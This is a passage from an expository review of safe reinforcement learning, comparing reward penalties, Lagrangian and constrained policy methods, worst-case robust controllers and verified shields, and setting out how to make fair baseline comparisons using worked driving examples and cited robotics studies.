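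The researchers' method, ROGER, did better than all of these. It had one violation in 50,000 steps and reached 0.6 metres per second, the same speed as the robot with no tilt penalty. That is twice the speed of the fixed-penalty robot on these rounded figures, although the paper gives the gap as 50%.

ROGER recalculates the weights at every step of the walk, from how close the robot is to its limits:

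$$\Delta = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i \big(\text{tilt}_i/\text{limit}_i\big)^2\Big)$$

Forward speed gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the tilt penalties share the remaining Δ. If the robot leans 0.1 radians to one side, half the limit, Δ is 0.25 and speed has a weight of 0.75. At the limit, speed has zero weight, so the robot learns only to lean less. The method uses a cautious estimate of the tilt to allow for the randomness of the robot's exploration.

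The fixed penalty's three violations all occurred with the setting that won the grid search. The total excludes the violations by robots that trained with the rejected settings. On a real 60 kg robot, any bad setting could cause a fall. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong later trained a physical robot with ROGER in five trials of almost an hour each, and it did not fall.

They also compared ROGER with fixed weights on a simulated one-legged hopper. ROGER's hopper travelled 20% further, with 57% less torque and 59% less tilt. However, the fixed weights were the defaults of a standard software package, so this result is weaker evidence of what a penalty can achieve than the comparison that used a weight found by search.

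A much smaller penalty was enough in a grid world from *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026). An agent had 80 steps to reach a goal worth 1 point on a ten-by-ten grid where a fifth of the squares were lava. The researchers tried nine fixed penalty weights for stepping on lava, from 0 to 1, using five seeds, and evaluated the trained agents over 1,000 episodes. The smallest nonzero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum.

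The size of this effect comes partly from the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes several attempts from the same starting point and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. The size of the penalty weight therefore cancels out in any group where the attempts differ only in their lava visits. Suppose all eight attempts in a group reach the goal, and one of them steps on lava once. With a weight of 0.01, that attempt earns 0.99 and the others earn 1. The standard deviation is about 0.0033, so the attempt that touched lava scores −2.65. With a weight of 1, that attempt earns 0, but the standard deviation is 100 times larger, so its score is still −2.65.

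Girgis and colleagues consider this a fault, because a designer who sets a weight of 0.01 presumably wants lava to matter very little. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights. With this change, lava visits fell gradually as the weight rose, and the agent reached the goal more often. For a designer who wants no lava visits at all, the original behaviour looks more like a success, although the agent reached the goal less often.

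Fixed weights did badly in the same paper's driving experiment. The researchers started with a model that had learned to plan a car's path from recorded human driving, then trained it further with GRPO. The fixed-weight agents earned reward for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving in the right direction, and a combined measure of progress and comfort. The researchers tried equal weights and, after looking at the starting model's mistakes, a set that gave 80% of the weight to staying on the drivable area.

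The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and a serious violation reduces it to zero for that scene. The model scored 0.651 before the extra training. Girgis and colleagues trained four fixed-weight agents, using each set of weights with both ways of standardising. All four scored lower than the original model, between 0.445 and 0.623. Two Lagrangian versions of GRPO scored higher, at 0.743 and 0.774.

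With fixed equal weights and ordinary standardisation, the model's progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.968, but the share of scenes in which it stayed on the drivable area fell from 78.9% to 62.5%. The best Lagrangian version stayed there in 92.8% of scenes, with a progress score of 0.796. The comparison included only two sets of fixed weights, and the better set narrowed the gap considerably, so a fixed-weight agent could probably have done better. It is less clear how anyone would have found the right weights without many more training runs.

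### Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization

Adjusting the penalty is only slightly more complex than fixing it, and it has done well against more elaborate methods. The main historical evidence is from Safety Gym, where Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which surprised Ray and colleagues. CPO recalculates its penalty at every update, so it should have reacted to violations without the lag of a Lagrangian method.

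Later results mostly agree with this on safety. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) compares CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO on four tasks, using the same network designs throughout. CPO earned the highest return on two of the tasks but broke the cost limit on all four. The paper attributes the violations to approximation errors and notes that Ray and colleagues had reported the same thing. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wider range of robots, Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, followed by CPO-based methods.

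*GUARD* also reports that methods based on CPO kept their reward close to that of agents with no constraints, but became less safe as the tasks grew more complex. Lagrangian methods were the safest on legged robots but earned mediocre reward, and on robot arms they struggled to learn the task at all.

The clearest disagreement comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym. On tasks with a speed limit, CPO and related algorithms earned less reward than the alternatives, in line with the older result, but on navigation tasks they earned similar reward with fewer violations. The benchmark also has seven speed-limit tasks in which several controllers jointly move one robot. On those, a Lagrangian method had a higher reward than the corresponding version of CPO in four tasks and a lower cost in six. In the seventh, which used a swimming robot, its average cost was 60, against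 21 for the CPO version.

The 2019 finding has held up reasonably well for simulated walking and running, but less well for navigation. Including only one of the two methods in a comparison would be unwise, and recent papers generally include both. Belouadah and colleagues compare their 2026 algorithm with 11 existing methods on nine *Safety-Gymnasium* tasks. These baselines include Lagrangian PPO, CPO and three methods that build penalties into a constrained objective, but not an ordinary agent with a fixed penalty for each failure. The comparison therefore does not measure how much of the new algorithm's performance such an agent would have matched.

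### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is whether the agent has to give up reward to be safe. In the grid world it gave up very little. The goal was worth 1 point by any route, and 80 steps leave plenty of time for a detour on a ten-by-ten grid, so even a tiny penalty could make the safer route the better choice. In the driving experiment, making progress conflicted with staying on the road, and the outcome depended on the weights.

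The walking robot results are harder to interpret. ROGER's robot matched the speed of the robot with no tilt penalty while almost never breaking a limit, so it was possible to walk both fast and safely. The fixed penalty still halved the robot's speed. A likely reason is that it penalized every tilt, including small, harmless ones, while ROGER penalized tilts very little until the robot approached a limit. This can't be the whole explanation, since CRPO also produced a slow robot and its penalty only took over near the limit. But it does suggest that a penalty should match the failure the designers care about, and that one which covers too much will make the baseline look more conservative than it has to be.

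Tuning also explains some of the difference in results. The walking robot's penalty did well after a search that measured both reward and violations, and the quadrotor's best penalty came within 2% of the new method after a search over only four values. In the spaceship tasks, where the penalty did worst, its size was fixed. When a penalty baseline loses, it is therefore worth checking which numbers the researchers varied and whether the best result was at the edge of the range. Hao's best result was at the edge, since the largest of the three collision penalties, 10, gave the most clearance.

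Thorough tuning isn't always justified, though, because every penalty setting needs its own training run, with its own failures. At each of the four quadrotor settings, the drone was in violation for at least two thirds of its training steps. A penalty that works well after such a search is a strong baseline for a method that trains in simulation, but a much weaker one for a method that can learn on a physical robot at the first attempt.

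The last difference is how training handled failures. In three of the studies, agents had trouble learning when a failure ended the episode. Dalal and colleagues found that their spaceship kept hitting walls before it had learned where the reward was. In Hao's preliminary runs, the arm without the proximity penalty ended up colliding in 100% of training episodes, so Hao let it pass through the pillars instead. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that ending episodes early stopped their unfiltered agents from converging. An agent that fails early and often sees little of the task, so it has few chances to learn that being careful can earn it more reward. However, the Minmax agent still learned to avoid hazards in a task where touching one ended the episode.

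A penalty is easier to learn from when it responds to a warning sign. The walking robot lost some reward whenever it leaned, so it could learn to stay upright long before it came near its limit. Hao's proximity penalty worked the same way. The spaceship's penalty also began before contact, but at 1,000 points per step it seems to have punished the agent for exploring at all.

Some failures may also never occur during training. The robot arm was trained only with 3 cm pillars, so raising the collision penalty gave it no information about wider ones. Hao chose not to vary the pillar radius during training because the aim was to test unfamiliar widths. The arm that succeeded did so because its designer had required more clearance than a 3 cm pillar needs.

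## The worst-case robust controller

At the corner, a reward-penalty agent takes the wide turn only if its penalty is large enough for the share of wide cars. A worst-case robust controller takes it whatever that share is, because its designers don't use the probabilities. They collect the conditions that the controller may have to face in an uncertainty set, M, and look for the policy that solves

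$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{m\in M} J(\pi,m)$$

Each m is one model of the conditions, such as a particular car width, and J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π if m is correct. The designers find each policy's lowest expected return across the models in M, then choose the policy whose lowest expected return is highest.

Here M contains a narrow car and a wide car. The driver can make either turn immediately, or first run the width test, which deducts 1.5 points, and then make the turn that suits the car.

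| Policy | Narrow car | Wide car | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | 10 | 0, with a collision | 0 | 6 |
| Wide turn | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Test first | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Of the three options, the wide turn has the highest worst-case score, so the controller takes it. It would make the same choice even if only one car in a million were wide, but a reward-penalty agent would then need a λ of about 4 million to do so.

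This caution lowers the average score. Testing first also avoids every collision, and it earns 0.9 × 8.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 8.1 points on average, 2.1 more than the wide turn. But testing beats the wide turn only when the car is narrow. In the worst case the car is wide, so the test lowers the score by 1.5 points and only confirms what the designers had already assumed.

Designers who minimise regret would choose to test first. A policy's regret is the best possible score under the actual conditions minus the policy's own score. The regret is 4 for making the wide turn in a narrow car and 6 for making the tight turn in a wide car, but it is never above 1.5 for testing first. However, *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015) notes that most work on robust policies has focused on max-min.

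Minimising regret can be dangerous, though. If there is no test and the wide turn earns only 3 points, the largest regret is 3 for the tight turn and 7 for the wide turn. The regret rule therefore selects the tight turn, which leads to a collision in a wide car, while max-min still selects the wide turn.

Even max-min avoids the collision only because the collision has the lowest score in the table. If a collision still earned 7 points, the controller would take the tight turn. Designers therefore have to give failures a very low score, or rule out every policy that fails under some model in M.

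### Robust Markov decision processes

The corner involves so few policies that a table can hold them all. The standard mathematical description of a longer task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the states, actions and rewards, and the probability of each next state. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that estimates of them are often far from accurate.

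A robust MDP replaces each estimate with a set of possibilities. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, attaches a set of probability distributions P(s, a) to every state s and action a. The value of a state then comes from the robust version of a calculation known as a Bellman step:

$$V(s)\ \leftarrow\ \max_a\ \min_{p\in P(s,a)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

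For each action, the robust Bellman step adds the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state, using the transition probabilities in the set that make that value lowest. It then keeps the action with the highest total. An ordinary Bellman step does the same calculation with a single fixed choice of transition probabilities.

Suppose a car reaches a bridge that may be icy. Crossing fast earns 2 points and crossing slowly earns 1. The far side is worth 10 points, or 9 after discounting with γ = 0.9. A slow car always gets across, but a fast car skids with probability p and earns nothing more. Crossing fast is therefore worth 2 + 9(1 − p) = 11 − 9p, and crossing slowly is worth 1 + 9 = 10.

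Engineers have recorded 10 skids in 100 fast crossings. Under the estimate p = 0.1, the fast crossing is worth 10.1, so an ordinary step chooses it. But the data are compatible with skid rates from about 5% to 18%. At 18%, the fast crossing is worth only 9.38, so the robust step chooses the slow one and gives the bridge a value of 10.

Computers repeat this step over all states until the values converge. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to a tenth of its initial size within 22 rounds.

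The worst case here means the worst model in the set, not the worst luck. If the engineers knew that the skid rate was exactly 10%, the set would contain only that model, and the controller would cross fast and accept a skid at one crossing in ten. This distinction didn't matter at the corner, because the car's width determines the outcome there. A designer who wants no skids needs either a heavy penalty for them or a rule that every possible outcome must satisfy.

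The step works because of a condition that Iyengar calls rectangularity. In its simplest form, this condition means that the worst probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for another, so the computer can find each minimum separately. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that without such a condition, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard even for convex sets.

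Rectangularity can make a controller more cautious than its designers intended. Suppose the driver has ten corners ahead and has just passed through a gate that only a narrow car fits. A rectangular set still lets the car's width differ from corner to corner, so the controller makes ten wide turns and earns 60 points, when ten tight turns would have earned 100 without a collision. The designers could fix this by making the observed width part of the state. They could also use a non-rectangular set that links the width across corners. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, covers several non-rectangular sets.

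### What a larger uncertainty set costs

Adding conditions to M can never raise a policy's lowest score, and often lowers it. Suppose the designers start to worry about lorries that are too wide even for the wide turn. The driver can also take a detour, which works for every vehicle but earns only 2 points.

| Vehicles in M | Controller's choice | Guaranteed score | Points given up in a narrow car |
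|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow car | Tight turn | 10 | 0 |
| Narrow and wide cars | Wide turn | 6 | 4 |
| Narrow and wide cars, lorry | Detour | 2 | 8 |

A driver who only uses a narrow car now loses 8 points at every corner because the controller allows for a lorry that never appears. This loss is the controller's conservatism. Testing first would still have a regret of at most 1.5, no matter how many vehicles the designers added.

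The loss grows more smoothly when M is a range of probabilities. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) studies sets with a budget for how far the probabilities may stray from an estimate. In one Bellman step, raising the budget lowers the worst-case return by at most an amount proportional to the increase. At the bridge, each percentage point added to the highest skid rate lowers the worst-case return of a fast crossing by 0.09 points. Once that rate exceeds about 11%, the controller crosses slowly and loses nothing further.

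Data can shrink the set again. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) derives a confidence region from past observations and chooses the policy with the best worst case inside it. With 1,000 skids in 10,000 fast crossings, a 95% confidence interval for the skid rate would be about 9.4% to 10.6%. The worst case of a fast crossing would then be about 10.05, so the controller would cross fast. However, this makes the guarantee probabilistic, because the true rate may lie outside the interval.

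### Keeping a robot within its limits

A robot's position and speed are continuous, and engineers usually want both to stay within limits whatever happens. Robust model predictive control is a common way to do this. At each time step, a computer uses a model of the robot to plan a short sequence of actions, applies only the first, and plans again from wherever the robot ends up.

Brunke and colleagues describe a widely used version that surrounds the plan with a "tube". Suppose a robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre of a corridor. A simple feedback controller continually steers it back towards the plan, and engineers have calculated that bumps and wheel slip can push it at most 0.2 metres off the plan. If the plan stays within 0.8 metres of the centre, the robot stays within 1 metre. The plan must also leave some steering power in reserve for the corrections and end in a region where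 a known controller can take over safely.

A larger uncertainty set makes the tube wider. If the engineers double their bound to 0.4 metres, the plan must stay within 0.6 metres, even on a smooth floor. If the bound reaches 1 metre, the planner has almost no room, and any larger bound makes the problem unsolvable. Brunke and colleagues say that preparing for the worst case in this way usually leads to poor performance.

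Reachability analysis checks actions before the robot takes them. From the current state, a program calculates every state the robot could reach under any disturbance in M. If all of them are safe, and each leaves at least one safe action available, the robot can go ahead. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a valid check may reject safe actions but must never approve an unsafe one.

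Engineers can also calculate in advance a region from which the robot can always stay safe. An online check then only has to confirm that the next state will be inside that region, which is faster than looking many steps ahead. The same calculation can supply an emergency controller.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the true conditions lie in M. A controller designed for narrow and wide cars can drive a lorry into the wall without warning. Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers everything about the real system that matters for safety, including measurement errors. Even with a perfect model of the road, a car could hit the kerb if its camera misjudged the distance by more than the designers had allowed for.

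The calculation also has to be sound, meaning that its approximations never leave out a state the robot could reach. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) does this by keeping a separate range for each variable. Suppose a car is between 2 and 3 metres along a road and moving at 1 to 2 metres per second. A second later, its position is between 3 and 5 metres. If the car could only be at the 3-metre mark when moving at less than 2 metres per second, it could not reach 5 metres, but the program would include that position anyway, making the result safe but slightly too cautious.

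Approximations in the model make the controller more conservative, even when engineers know the conditions well. Anderson and colleagues built their models by hand and replaced curved functions, such as sines, with straight-line upper and lower bounds, because exact versions would have made verification infeasible. These bounds allow motions that no real car could make, and the controller has to be safe for those too.

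Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often settle for "legal" safety, which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as failures. A car with this guarantee may still be hit, so researchers comparing it with a learned driver should count such collisions the same way for both.

### Why this is a useful baseline

The robust controller shows how much reward a fixed design can earn with no failures in M, and a learned method should earn more than that. At the corner, the robust controller earns 6 points. The tight turn earns more on average, but it causes some collisions.

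A driver that tests first makes a real improvement, averaging 8.1 points by using information that the controller didn't collect. If the driver knew the width without testing, it would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 points. The controller scores 3.6 points less than that because it is uncertain about the width, and the test recovers 2.1 of those points. A method for cautious learning should be able to demonstrate this kind of gain.

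The choice of M can make the robust controller look easier to beat than it is. If the designers include lorries, the controller earns 2 points, and a learned driver that averages 5 looks successful. Testing both methods only on narrow and wide cars would not show that the controller scores lower because it also guards against lorries. A robust baseline is therefore most informative when its set is about as large as the range of conditions the learned method must handle.

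### Learned substitutes without guarantees

Solving the max-min problem exactly can be difficult, so researchers often train an agent to handle bad conditions instead. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Pinto and co-authors introduced in 2017, a second agent learns to lower the first agent's reward by disturbing it, while the first learns to earn reward despite the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues used this method as a baseline in their study of cautious adaptation.

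The training resembles a max-min calculation, but the adversary finds only the disturbances that it happens to learn. If it misses the worst one, the first agent looks safer than it is. A learned agent that withstands its adversary therefore has no guarantee, even within the range of disturbances the adversary could have tried. A sound calculation, by contrast, may make a policy look worse than it is.

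Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* that Pinto and co-authors' adversary could change only a few things, such as mass and friction, and that the agent may remain vulnerable to changes in others. The adversary aimed to lower the average reward, which isn't the same as looking for catastrophes.

Pan and colleagues' method trains several estimates of each action's value and treats disagreement between them as risk. The driving agent prefers actions with low disagreement, the adversary prefers actions with high disagreement, and the two take turns controlling the same simulated car. The adversary had to join late because an agent that faced it from the start never earned any reward. Pan and colleagues report that the driving agent crashed substantially less often than agents trained without an adversary. This result is evidence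 that adversarial training can help, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on crashes.

Another substitute is to maximise the average over the worst outcomes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The designer chooses what fraction of outcomes to count, say the worst 20%. The tight turn then averages 5, because half of these outcomes are collisions. Testing first averages 6.5 and the wide turn averages 6, so the driver tests first. With the worst 10%, the driver makes the wide turn, as the robust controller does, and with the worst 50% it makes the tight turn.

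CVaR can therefore produce less conservative behaviour than max-min, but unlike max-min it depends on how likely each outcome is. If one car in 10,000 is wide, the worst 20% of tight turns average 9.995 points, and the driver collides with every wide car. Estimating the average by sampling also has the same problem with rare failures as penalty agents do, because the sample may contain no bad outcomes, as Pan and colleagues note.

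### Comparisons between control and learning

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers have traditionally tested their methods on different software. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a shared set of simulated tasks for both groups. The tasks involve balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor in one or two dimensions. Researchers can give a method the equations of motion, set limits on the robot, and add disturbances to the robot's commands, sensors or physical properties.

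Their robustness test used the cart and pole. Five controllers had to keep the pole balanced as the researchers changed its length or added random noise to the cart's commands:

- LQR, a classical controller that minimises squared errors using a simplified model of the motion
- GP-MPC, a predictive controller that learns corrections to its model and leaves wider margins where it is uncertain
- PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the earlier experiments
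- PPO trained with random pole lengths, a technique known as domain randomisation
- RAP, which trains an agent against a population of adversaries that disturb its commands

Changes in pole length affected the two model-based controllers less than the learned agents. Training with random lengths made PPO more robust to these changes. RAP did well against noise in the commands, which resembled its training conditions, but was less robust to a different pole length. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller cope with similar systems.

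The result for RAP illustrates well why adversarial training is a weak substitute for a guarantee. However, none of the five controllers maximises its worst-case return over a stated set, and LQR is designed for a single model. The test therefore compares methods that have a model with methods that don't, and provides little evidence about how much performance worst-case design sacrifices.

The other experiments in the suite show how much a model helps. GP-MPC started with badly overestimated physical parameters, yet the learned agents needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match its performance before training. GP-MPC then reached its best performance with a tenth of their data or less. In a quadrotor test where the path went outside the permitted region, GP-MPC found a compromise that stayed within the limits, while PPO with the safety layer from Dalal and colleagues struggled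 to both follow the path and stay within the limits.

Krasowski and colleagues focused on safety guarantees during learning. They trained five standard algorithms to balance a pendulum and hold a quadrotor steady, using ten seeds for each. They compared ordinary versions with versions that had one of three protections. The first replaced an unsafe action with a safe one, the second moved it to the nearest safe action, and the third let the agent choose only from safe actions.

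The protected agents never broke a safety limit. The unprotected agents broke limits during training on both tasks, even after their performance had levelled off. Replacing unsafe actions gave the highest reward on average. Adding a penalty each time the protection intervened raised the reward further, above the average for the unprotected agents, so a guarantee and a reward penalty can work well together.

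These tasks favoured safety guarantees in two ways. The researchers drew the quadrotor's disturbances from the same bounded set they had used to calculate the safe region, so the true conditions were guaranteed to be in M. Both tasks also reward the agent for staying close to one position, which is mostly what safety requires. A task where the fastest route passes close to a wall would be a harder test of conservatism.

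### A fixed shield against one that learns

Anderson and colleagues come closest to measuring what is lost with a fixed worst-case design. Their method, REVEL, uses a shield, a simple controller that takes over when the learning neural network picks an action that might be unsafe. While the shield is in control, the robot can never leave a known set of states, even under the worst conditions in the model. The robot takes the network's action if every possible next state is in this set. Otherwise, the shield chooses the action.

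Engineers build the first shield by hand. REVEL then trains the network for a while, constructs a new shield that imitates it, and proves that the new shield is safe before using it. Each shield is made of a few linear rules because verifying the network itself was too slow. The best available tools could not verify any of the networks within half an hour.

The researchers compared their system with three baselines on ten tasks, including driving, avoiding obstacles and following another car. The first baseline was the same system, but it kept the engineers' original worst-case shield throughout. The second was DDPG, an ordinary learning algorithm, with a reward penalty for safety violations. The third was Constrained Policy Optimization.

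REVEL outperformed the fixed shield on four of the ten tasks, and by a large margin on two. In the car-following task, the fixed shield slowed down earliest, while REVEL closed the gap further before braking and still avoided a crash. The final DDPG and Constrained Policy Optimization policies crashed into the lead car.

The penalty agent and Constrained Policy Optimization each broke safety limits during training on eight of the ten tasks. On its eight, the penalty agent averaged from 4 to 4,956 violations per run, and Constrained Policy Optimization averaged from 1 to 9,906. The penalty agent had fewer violations than Constrained Policy Optimization on five tasks and more on four. REVEL's reward was competitive with or better than the penalty agent's on seven tasks, so it usually gave up little performance for safety.

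On one noisy driving task, REVEL took about 16 minutes to train the network and 7 hours to construct shields. On the car-following task, where the safety requirement was simpler, constructing the shields took less than a minute.

Improving the shield helped on four tasks even though the worst-case model M stayed the same, so some of the fixed shield's conservatism came from the shield and not from M. Anderson and colleagues list the fixed model as a limitation because REVEL cannot use what it learns about the environment to make M smaller.

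However, the fixed shield was always wrapped around a learning agent and overrode the agent's actions only when they weren't provably safe. A robust controller acting alone would probably have earned less reward. The main experiments in these three papers don't include such a controller, so they can't show how much of the reward required learning.

### Many dimensions, or no model

Many machine-learning researchers would object that robust control works only on small problems, and the evidence partly supports them. The computation required by one exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues consider it infeasible beyond four. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables require 100 million points, and the six variables of a quadrotor moving in two dimensions would require a trillion. Brunke and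 colleagues warn that the restrictions that make robust MDPs solvable can limit them to toy problems.

But planning for the worst case doesn't always make the problem much harder. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) gives an algorithm for finite MDPs with the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary Bellman calculation. A robust version may therefore need only slightly more computation if the ordinary problem is small enough to solve exactly, but it will be too large to solve if the ordinary problem already is.

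Engineers can often reduce the number of dimensions by describing the robot with a simpler model and treating everything the model leaves out as a disturbance, though this makes the result more conservative. A newer family of reachability methods, which tracks simple shapes instead of grid points, usually scales polynomially. Krasowski and colleagues used a scalable method of this kind for their six-variable quadrotor, but converting the result into the form their safety checks needed would have taken too much computation for much larger systems. They acknowledge that few studies cover complex nonlinear systems with many dimensions.

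REVEL's approach may also help with scaling. Rohin Shah argues in the Alignment Newsletter that machine learning scales well partly because it can ignore almost all possible inputs. Similarly, REVEL's shields only have to cover the states that the current policy visits, whereas an ordinary shield has to be correct for every state. The ten tasks were too small to test whether this is enough for much larger problems.

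The lack of a model is a more serious obstacle. Krasowski and colleagues say that hard guarantees require a model of whatever matters for safety. That model can be much simpler than a model of the whole task. In one study that Shah describes, an agent learned from images while an object detector supplied the positions needed for the safety check, and the system remained safe as long as detection errors were small. But somebody still had to define the unsafe positions, and Shah considers vague safety requirements the main difficulty in applying formal verification to AI alignment.

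Researchers can still include a cautious baseline when no model is available. They can test a range of fixed policies, such as driving at different speeds, and keep the one with the highest reward among those that never failed under any tested condition. This policy has no guarantee outside those conditions, but it takes little effort to find, and a learned safety method should be able to beat it.

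## What a fair comparison must include

A new method may outperform a baseline because its algorithm is better, or because its designers gave it something the baseline lacked. At the corner, the driver who tests first does better than both the worst-case robust controller and a penalty agent that has no way to test. The table shows what happens when the penalty agent can also test. Scores are averages before penalties.

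| Driver | May test? | Choice | Average score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty agent, λ = 20 | No | Tight turn | 9.0 | 10% |
| Penalty agent, λ = 40 | No | Wide turn | 6.0 | 0% |
| Worst-case robust controller | Yes | Wide turn | 6.0 | 0% |
| New method | Yes | Test first | 8.1 | 0% |
| Penalty agent, λ = 5 | Yes | Tight turn | 9.0 | 10% |
| Penalty agent, λ = 20 | Yes | Test first | 8.1 | 0% |

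Once the penalty agent can test, it no longer needs a λ above 30 to stop colliding. Testing first is worth 8.1 at any λ because it never fails, while the tight turn is worth 9 − 0.1λ, so the agent tests whenever λ exceeds 9. The new method then has no advantage over the penalty agent, but it still leads the robust controller by 2.1 points because the max-min rule still selects the wide turn. A researcher could fairly say that collecting information beats fixed caution at this corner, but not that an agent needs a new algorithm to learn to do this.

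### Equal information

The test only helps an agent that has a memory. If the penalty agent chooses each action from the current camera image alone, it no longer has the result when it reaches the turn. It would lose 1.5 points by testing and then act the same at the turn, so it would not test at any λ. Researchers who compared it with a new method that had a memory might conclude that penalties don't teach agents to gather information, when the problem was the missing memory.

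Records of past failures can cause a similar mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, study robots that must avoid dead ends, states from which failure is unavoidable. Their method, DEA-RRL, first learns a recovery policy from recorded experience. During training and use, this policy takes over whenever the robot's next action looks too dangerous. The recordings contain 2 million steps, half from an ordinary agent's training and half from random actions, and include many failures.

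The researchers compared DEA-RRL with RRL, an older recovery method that also learns from recordings, and with WCSAC, a Lagrangian method that had no recordings. On one of the simpler navigation tasks, WCSAC failed 1,453 times during training, RRL 311 times and DEA-RRL 119 times. Only the difference of 192 between RRL and DEA-RRL clearly counts in favour of the new algorithm, because RRL had already prevented over 1,100 failures with the help of recordings. Comparing DEA-RRL with WCSAC alone would make the new algorithm appear to prevent over 1,300 failures. The totals also leave out the failures that happened while the researchers were collecting the recordings.

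Classical controllers can lack information too. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examines comparisons between learned and classical quadrotor controllers and finds that the two sides had unequal access to the score the researchers were optimising, to data, and to the upcoming path. A controller given only its current target will tend to lag behind one given the path ahead. Correcting these differences improved both controllers and closed the apparent gap between them, so some earlier wins may have had little to do with learning.

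*A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) compares six classical controllers with five learned policies for an underwater robot. All eleven receive the same guidance signals, and the same code scores them.

Practice environments and models also count as information. It is unfair to compare a penalty agent that trained only in narrow cars with a new method that trained in cars of every width. If the new method knows the equations of motion, the fairest penalty agent would also plan with them, much as Thomas and colleagues' agent plans with a learned model. If researchers can't give both the same information, they should credit the gain to the method and its information together.

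### Equal budgets

Agents improve with training, so every method should get the same number of training steps, counting any pretraining. Otherwise, researchers may conclude that their method learns better when it only trained for longer.

A fair comparison also needs a tuning budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines a strong baseline as one that researchers tuned with at least as much care and computing power as their own method. It warns that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear against such a baseline. It also asks researchers to state the budget, for instance 30 validation runs followed by final tests with fixed settings on five held-out seeds.

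Thirty tuning runs are plenty for a penalty agent, which has a single safety setting. A method with six settings would need 64 runs just to try every combination of two values per setting. The same budget therefore allows a much more thorough search of the simpler method's settings, but the comparison is still fair because being easy to tune is an advantage.

### Competent implementation

A baseline can have the same information and budget as the new method and still lose because of a poor implementation. *GUARD* reduces this risk by building all its safety methods on the same version of TRPO, with the same small network and training procedure. Any difference in performance between two methods should then come from their safety components, although the shared settings may suit some components better than others.

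Additions meant to help a baseline can also weaken it. When *Leveling the Playing Field* gave the classical controller a standard feedback rule in place of information about the path ahead, the controller did worse than with neither. The paper suggests that part of the rule was sensitive to the automatic tuning.

An easy check is to compare every baseline with a rule that needs no training, such as driving straight ahead or choosing actions at random. A baseline that does worse than such a rule has failed to learn the task, so beating it provides very little evidence about its approach to safety.

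### Enough seeds

Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies, because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration depend on random numbers. In Yun and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, a Lagrangian agent was safe in 58.6% of 10,000 test episodes. Those episodes came from ten trained policies, with 1,000 episodes each, and at least one policy was never safe. The 95% interval for the typical policy ran from 19% to 100%. If the 10,000 episodes had been independent, the margin of error would have been about one percentage point.

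A study with a single seed could therefore have reported that this method was hopeless or nearly perfect, depending on the seed. Running more test episodes would only have measured the same policy more precisely.

### Separate counts for training and use

On a harder navigation task from the DEA-RRL study, with a simulated car, the Lagrangian method WCSAC did better than DEA-RRL after training. It earned 18.7 points to DEA-RRL's 15.4 and failed in 3.5% of test episodes, compared with 9.1% for DEA-RRL. During training, however, WCSAC failed 6,199 times and DEA-RRL failed 786 times. A fair comparison must report both training failures and the trained policies' results, because they favor different methods.

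The choice depends on where training takes place and how long the policy will be in use. In a simulator, training failures do no harm, and WCSAC is clearly better on this task. If failures in training and in use were equally bad, DEA-RRL would start with 5,413 fewer failures, and that lead would shrink by 0.056 failures per episode of use. Its total would stay lower for about the first 97,000 episodes, ignoring the failures in its recordings.

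### Comparing reward-failure frontiers

Most safety methods have a setting that makes them more or less cautious, so a single result depends partly on where the researchers set it. Suppose a new method earns 80 points and fails in 2% of episodes, while a penalty agent earns 90 points and fails in 5%. Neither is better on both measures. If a larger penalty would cut the baseline's failure rate to 2%, the new method is better if the baseline then earns 70 points and worse if it earns 85, but we can't tell which from the original results.

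A reward-failure frontier shows how much reward a method can achieve at different failure rates. To trace one, researchers train each method at several settings, such as different penalty weights, cost limits or uncertainty sets. They plot reward against failure rate and drop any policy if another from the same method has both higher reward and a lower failure rate. They can fill the gaps between the remaining points by choosing at random between two trained policies.

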